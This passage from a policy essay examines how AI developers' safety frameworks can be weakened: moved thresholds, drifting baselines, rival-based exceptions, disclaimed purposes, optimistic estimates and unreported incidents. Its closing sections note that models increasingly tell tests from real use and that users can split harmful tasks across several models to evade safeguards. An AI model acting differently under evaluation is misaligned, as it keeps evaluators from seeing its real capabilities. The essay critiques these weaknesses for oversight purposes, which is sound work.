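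Anthropic's rules have a similar weakness. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't properly judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, so a company that wanted to avoid a review under such a rule would have another reason not to declare a crossing.

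Some protections against this exist. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review at any time, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted reports. Anthropic also says it is working towards regular outside reviews, and METR's criticism of its February report shows that reviewers can disagree in public. Anthropic wants expert reviewers whose income and reputation don't depend entirely on AI companies, but it acknowledges that no well-established organisations do this kind of work.

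### Redrawing the line

A company can move a threshold it doesn't like. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Many of the changes had good reasons, but some also made the policy easier to satisfy.

Two weeks before publishing version 3.0, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its newest model had crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold and a higher one with a single threshold at roughly the higher level. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic no longer commits to writing this explanation, although its Risk Reports may cover some of the same ground. They also note that the company removed radiological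 and nuclear weapons from its list without explaining why.

Anthropic had been working on the rewrite for a long time, so the timing doesn't show that the company moved the threshold to avoid crossing it. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a threshold was changed to correct it or to evade it.

A company can also keep a threshold but weaken the safeguards required once a model crosses it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed its level 3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that run its models. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protection. Anthropic said the threats this level addressed did not justify protection against such insiders. That may be right, but the explanation would be more convincing if Anthropic had given it before it needed the change.

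OpenAI was also revising its rules while a model was close to a threshold. In its 2025 framework, the company said it expected to update the document before any model reached a Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress on 18 August, when OpenAI thought Astra might already have reached a Critical level. OpenAI had already disclosed that finding under the old rules, so the rewrite did not help it avoid disclosure.

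A good safeguard would be to judge any model already in training by both the old and new rules and publish both results. A company could still correct a bad threshold, but everyone would see whether the correction changed the outcome. Anthropic already publishes marked-up comparisons of some versions of its rules, which help readers find changes in wording but don't show how a particular model would have done under each version. The drawback of applying both sets of rules is that a company may have to keep running tests for a threshold it has good reason to think is useless.

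### Choosing the baseline

Measuring marginal risk makes sense when a company wants to know what difference its own model makes, but it lets the company choose what to compare the model with. If the company always compares a new model with its previous release, risk can creep up through a series of small increases.

Suppose the existing risk is 1% a year and each release adds 10% to the risk left by the last. The first release raises it to 1.1%. Each increase seems minor, but after ten releases the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times the original level. If the company had promised never to exceed the original risk by more than half, it would have broken that promise with the fifth release, when the risk reached 1.1⁵, or about 1.61 times the original.

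Risk can also build up when each model is compared with a rival's. Two companies could take turns releasing models, each 10% riskier than the other's latest. After five releases each, the risk would be about 2.6 times its starting level, and both companies could truthfully say they had never gone more than 10% beyond what was already available.

A fixed baseline prevents this drift, which is why both Anthropic and OpenAI compare some abilities with what people could do using the tools of an earlier year. But Anthropic admitted in its 2025 policy that using the online resources of 2023 as a baseline was hard in practice. Search engines now include AI-written answers, and people who have used recent models can't forget what they learned from them. Testers could give a comparison group an archive of old web pages and an old model, but they have to guess more as the baseline gets older.

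### When rivals have weaker safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules that let them do less if competitors do less. OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI introduced it.

OpenAI's defence is that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk for everyone and makes OpenAI's own safeguards less effective, because criminals blocked on ChatGPT could get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI also promised to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed before adjusting anything. It would have to admit the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

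These conditions rule out a full race to the bottom, but they still let the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60%. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival would allow OpenAI to drop to 61%. OpenAI would then have to rely on its own judgement that the change added little risk, which outsiders would find hard to check. The rival might also improve its filters or withdraw its model a month later, leaving OpenAI with weak safeguards that it could no longer justify by pointing to the rival.

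Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a very narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund describe how the second version broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed, or was about to cross, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. They warn that using such an exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot.

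Under Version 3.0, Anthropic starts with more modest commitments for future models and promises to do more if other companies do too, or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started with strong safeguards and kept the option of weakening them. The protections already in place did not change.

Anthropic defends this as a response to a collective action problem: every company would be better off if all were careful, but a company that is careful alone loses out. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. In July 2026, Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

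The defence is partly reasonable, because a company can't control its competitors. But every company can make the same argument by pointing to the others. A company also has to judge its rivals' safeguards from the outside, and it has a commercial interest in finding them weak.

Anthropic has added some checks. If AI risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies heavily on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. These steps make the decision more visible, but the approvers still belong to the company or its own oversight structure.

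The strongest countermeasure is a rule that applies to every developer, so that nobody gains by being careless. Anthropic thinks its recommendations would probably work best if third parties judged the safety arguments of all leading developers. A national law can't do this alone, because foreign companies can still release models that anyone can download.

### Disclaiming a purpose

A context-based threshold gives a company an incentive to describe its product carefully. In the United States, for example, whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. An app marketed as a treatment for an anxiety disorder is generally a device, while one marketed for relaxation can count as a "general wellness" product and avoid most of the rules, even if both contain the same breathing exercises.

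This distinction is often sensible, since regulators have little reason to examine every meditation app. It is harder to apply when a product does something that doctors use for diagnosis. In July 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes fitness wristbands, about a feature that estimated blood pressure. Whoop called it a wellness feature, but the FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company says about it. Even the FDA found it hard to settle on a line, and in January 2026 it relaxed its guidance to allow some wearable products to report blood pressure for wellness purposes.

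An AI company could do the same under the EU's AI Act, where a system that ranks job applicants is high-risk. It could sell a "document comparison tool", state that customers must not use it for hiring, and advertise it to recruitment agencies. A regulator can respond as the FDA did, by looking at what the product does and how the company sells it. For a hosted system, the regulator could also ask for usage records, and give the disclaimer very little weight if a third of the documents were job applications.

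This works less well for general-purpose models, which have thousands of uses. A developer may honestly not know that a customer has started using its model to choose employees, and checking would mean reading more of its customers' data.

### Favourable estimates and missing incidents

A risk estimate multiplies several uncertain figures, so a company can lower the result a lot by choosing slightly optimistic values. If it lowers its estimates of the number of attacks, their success rate and the damage per attack by 30% each, the estimated risk falls by about two-thirds (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The surveyed experts gave an average rating of 1.44 to the concern that companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold.

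Publishing the assumptions lets outsiders replace a doubtful figure and see whether the system still passes. This doesn't help when the evidence is secret, as it may be for biological weapons, or when nobody has better figures.

Incident triggers are harder to dispute once investigators have established the facts, but a company can keep the facts from being established. If reporting an incident might halt sales, the company has a reason to keep fewer records or to classify the event as a harmless malfunction. Laws that require incident reports make doing so riskier for the company, especially if employees can speak up. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

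Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the US aviation regulator generally does not punish an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The protection doesn't extend to crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could reward companies for reporting near misses. But if a near miss also led to restrictions on the model, as it would under some incident triggers, the company would still have a reason not to report it.

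### Users

Users can make the results of a company's capability tests less relevant without taking part in the tests. When access depends on who someone is, a criminal can pose as a security researcher or borrow a real researcher's account. Identity checks and monitoring make this harder, but they also somewhat reduce legitimate users' access and privacy.

Someone can also divide a harmful task among several models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that this lets people complete harmful tasks that none of the models would complete alone. Each developer could correctly report that its model was below a threshold even if the combination was dangerous. This is a problem for any threshold that applies to one model at a time, including an outcome threshold based on whether a particular model would enable a disaster.

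Evaluators can test a new model alongside models that attackers can already get, and measure what they can do together. They can't test every combination, so they would have to choose the most worrying ones. Companies could also share information about suspicious accounts, since each may see only a part of the job that looks harmless. Privacy law and competition between companies limit how much they can share, and a model running on the user's own computer leaves no records for anyone to compare.

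### Products that behave differently under test

A test can badly mislead regulators when the product can detect it. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

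Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software that cheated emissions tests, but an AI developer might not know that its test results were misleading, so punishing dishonest companies would not be enough.

Outsiders exposed Volkswagen's deception by changing the test. Researchers at West Virginia University drove cars fitted with portable measuring equipment on ordinary roads and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after US regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The European Union has since added road tests to its approval process for new cars.

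AI evaluators can make their tests more realistic too, and compare the results with records of a model's behavior in everyday work. The comparison with cars fails for the most dangerous abilities, because a researcher can safely measure exhaust on a public road but can't let a model attack a real power station to see whether it would succeed. Context-based limits are useful here because an engineer doesn't need test scores to check which tools and accounts a model can access. Incident reports can also reveal what the tests missed, but they would come too late to recall a model whose weights had been published.
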